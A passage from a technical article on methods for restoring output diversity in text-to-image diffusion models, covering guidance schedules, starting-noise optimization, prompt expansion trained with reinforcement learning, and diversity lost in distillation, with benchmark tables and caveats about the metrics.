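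A program can also vary the strength of guidance during generation. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that strong early guidance reduces differences in overall composition, and strong late guidance reduces differences in detail. It proposes weak guidance at the start and end, and strong guidance in the middle. But *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) found that limiting guidance to an interval made FLUX.1-dev's images no more varied than ordinary sampling did, so a team should test a schedule on its own model first.

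Lowering guidance can't restore variety that tuning has removed from the weights. It also doesn't help with a model such as Krea 2 Turbo, which already runs without guidance.

### Optimizing the starting noise

If some seeds still lead to different images, a program can search for them. *It's Never Too Late* starts with four random noises and generates four images. It then follows the gradient back through the generator to change the noises, leaving the model's weights alone. The loss is

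−λ₁ × average quality − λ₂ × diversity of the set + λ₃ × penalty for unlikely noise

The penalty keeps each noise about as large as ordinary random noise, since the model has learned to start from noise of that size.

The diversity measure should cover the whole set. A set of three identical images and one unrelated image has a mean distance of 0.5, the same as a set of four images that are each 0.5 apart. The Vendi score is 1.8 for the first set and 2.9 for the second, so an optimizer that uses it gains less from making a single image very different from the rest than one that uses mean distance. In the paper's user study, people preferred the sets made with measures of this kind.

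The table also includes "pink" noise, which is slightly stronger at low frequencies. The researchers tried it because their optimizer had mostly changed those frequencies.

| Model | Starting noise | DreamSim distance | Vendi score, out of 4 | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo | ordinary | 0.262 | 2.00 | 0.284 |
| SDXL-Turbo | pink | 0.296 | 2.14 | 0.285 |
| SDXL-Turbo | optimized | 0.457 | 4.00 | 0.292 |
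| FLUX.1 schnell | ordinary | 0.307 | 2.01 | 0.304 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | pink | 0.362 | 2.21 | 0.297 |
| FLUX.1 schnell | optimized | 0.446 | 2.75 | 0.293 |

The DreamSim distances, which rose by 74% and 45%, are better evidence of diversity than the perfect Vendi score, because the Vendi score was computed from the same image features that the optimizer used. The small rise in HPSv2 for SDXL-Turbo is weak evidence of better quality, because HPSv2 was part of the objective for that model.

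The main drawback of optimization is time. On an A100, one round takes 0.35 seconds for SDXL-Turbo and 1.1 seconds for FLUX.1 schnell. The runs in the table allowed up to 150 and 80 rounds respectively, or about 52 and 87 seconds for four images. Both models need only a few denoising steps, and a 40-step model would take far longer. Such waits may suit a studio preparing a mood board, but not a tool that should respond at once. Pink noise adds almost no time, so it is worth trying first, although it slightly lowered FLUX.1 schnell's quality score.

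Another approach, group inference, generates a large pool of images and keeps a varied subset. In *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, it gave the most diverse results of the existing methods tested on FLUX.1-dev, but it generated 64 or 128 images to select eight.

### Expanding the prompt

A model that draws every burning skull in orange may still draw a good woodcut skull on request. A prompt expander makes such requests by turning a short prompt into a detailed description. To add variety, it has to write a new description for each image. Using one long description for all eight seeds could make the images more alike, since detailed prompts specify more of the image. With ordinary noise, FLUX.1 schnell's average DreamSim distance between images was 0.307 on GenEval's short prompts but 0.197 on a set of prompts averaging 67 words.

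Lee and colleagues trained Krea 2's expander in two stages. They first had a language model turn long image captions into short, conversational prompts, and trained the expander to turn those prompts back into long captions. They included extra artistic images to teach it a wide range of styles, and added a slight bias towards photographs for prompts that call for realism.

They then used reinforcement learning. The expander writes several descriptions for a prompt, Krea's image model draws them, and reward models score the images for quality. Other checks test whether each description stays faithful to the original request. Checks for clearly unrequested or unacceptable content gate the whole reward, so high image quality can't make up for failing them.

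Lee and colleagues also reward variety, because without this reward the expander can settle on one safe style. The reward is based on differences between the DINOv3 embeddings of images drawn for the same prompt. When they gradually lowered its weight too far, the reward no longer preserved variety. If the safe style scores 0.05 higher for quality than its alternatives, for example, a diversity reward of 0.10 outweighs that advantage, but one of 0.02 doesn't.

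The paper doesn't report diversity scores with and without this reward, so the size of the reward's effect is unknown. The expander also can't bring back styles that the image model can no longer produce.

Prompt expansion always adds details the user didn't ask for. Someone who types "a red bicycle" may get one in the rain, one in a museum and one in watercolour. A studio might welcome that, but a customer who wanted a plain product picture would not. A tool should therefore show the expanded prompts and let users edit them or turn expansion off.

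### Variety lost in distillation

Many finished models are also distilled, which can reduce their diversity further. Wang and colleagues compared five distilled students with their slower teachers on four benchmarks, drawing 256 images per prompt. Every student did better than its teacher with one image, but the teacher overtook it in 16 of the 20 comparisons as the number of images grew. On three prompts that SD3.5-Large and its Turbo version always got right, the teacher's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as Turbo's by CLIP distance.

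How much diversity a model loses in distillation depends on the method. All four comparisons in which the student stayed ahead involved LCM-SDXL, which learns to follow its teacher's denoising path in fewer steps. Wang and colleagues also distilled FLUX.1-dev in three ways, keeping the student's architecture and the training data the same. MeanFlow, which learns a shortened path, kept diversity nearly constant. DMD2, which matches the distribution of finished images and adds an adversarial loss, lost much of the diversity. This kind of distribution matching penalizes a student for producing images its teacher rarely would, but not for leaving out images its teacher would produce. Krea 2's distillation applies distribution matching along the denoising path, so we should expect it to reduce diversity somewhat too, although this comparison didn't include it.

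Most of the diversity loss may occur in the first denoising step. In *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced only the first step of a four-step SD3-Medium student with the teacher's steps over the same interval. Diversity, measured by DINOv3 distance, rose from 0.214 to 0.312, higher than the full teacher's 0.269. Switching from teacher to student in this way resembles a handover between a base model and a tuned one.

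To avoid running the teacher each time, Tang and colleagues trained ReSeed, a tiny adapter that imitates the teacher's average velocity in the first step and is inactive afterward. On a four-step FLUX.1-dev student, it raised the distance from 0.158 to 0.234, close to the teacher's 0.242, and slowed generation by only 0.25%. Preference scores fell by up to 2.8% on the two Stable Diffusion 3 models. Users can scale the adapter up for more variety or down for better preference scores. A team that hasn't distilled its model yet can protect the first step during distillation, as *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) proposes. In Tang and colleagues' tests on SD3.5-M, that method gave about as much diversity as ReSeed.

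The community adapter for Krea 2 Turbo mentioned earlier, *Krea 2 Turbo — SDA Diversity LoRA (v1.0)*, applies a similar idea. Its developer, F16, used Krea 2 Raw as the teacher and trained the adapter so that switching from one noise sample to another would change Turbo's image in the same direction as it changes Raw's. Training took about two hours on one GPU.

On 10 prompts with 16 seeds each, the average CLIP distance between images rose by 85%, from 0.030 to 0.055, while the HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.299. The adapter must be active only for the first two of Turbo's eight steps, because leaving it on throughout lowered the preference score by 10% and damaged the images.

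The 85% figure probably overstates the visible change, because it is measured with CLIP features, which were also used in training. The standard deviation of pixel values, which doesn't depend on CLIP, rose by 34%. F16 doesn't report Raw's own diversity, so it is unclear how much of the loss the adapter recovered. Raw is the model before post-training, so the adapter may also bring back variety that Krea removed on purpose. Averaging a preference score over 160 images could easily hide the limb problems mentioned earlier. Before using the adapter in a product, a team should count such faults with it on and off.
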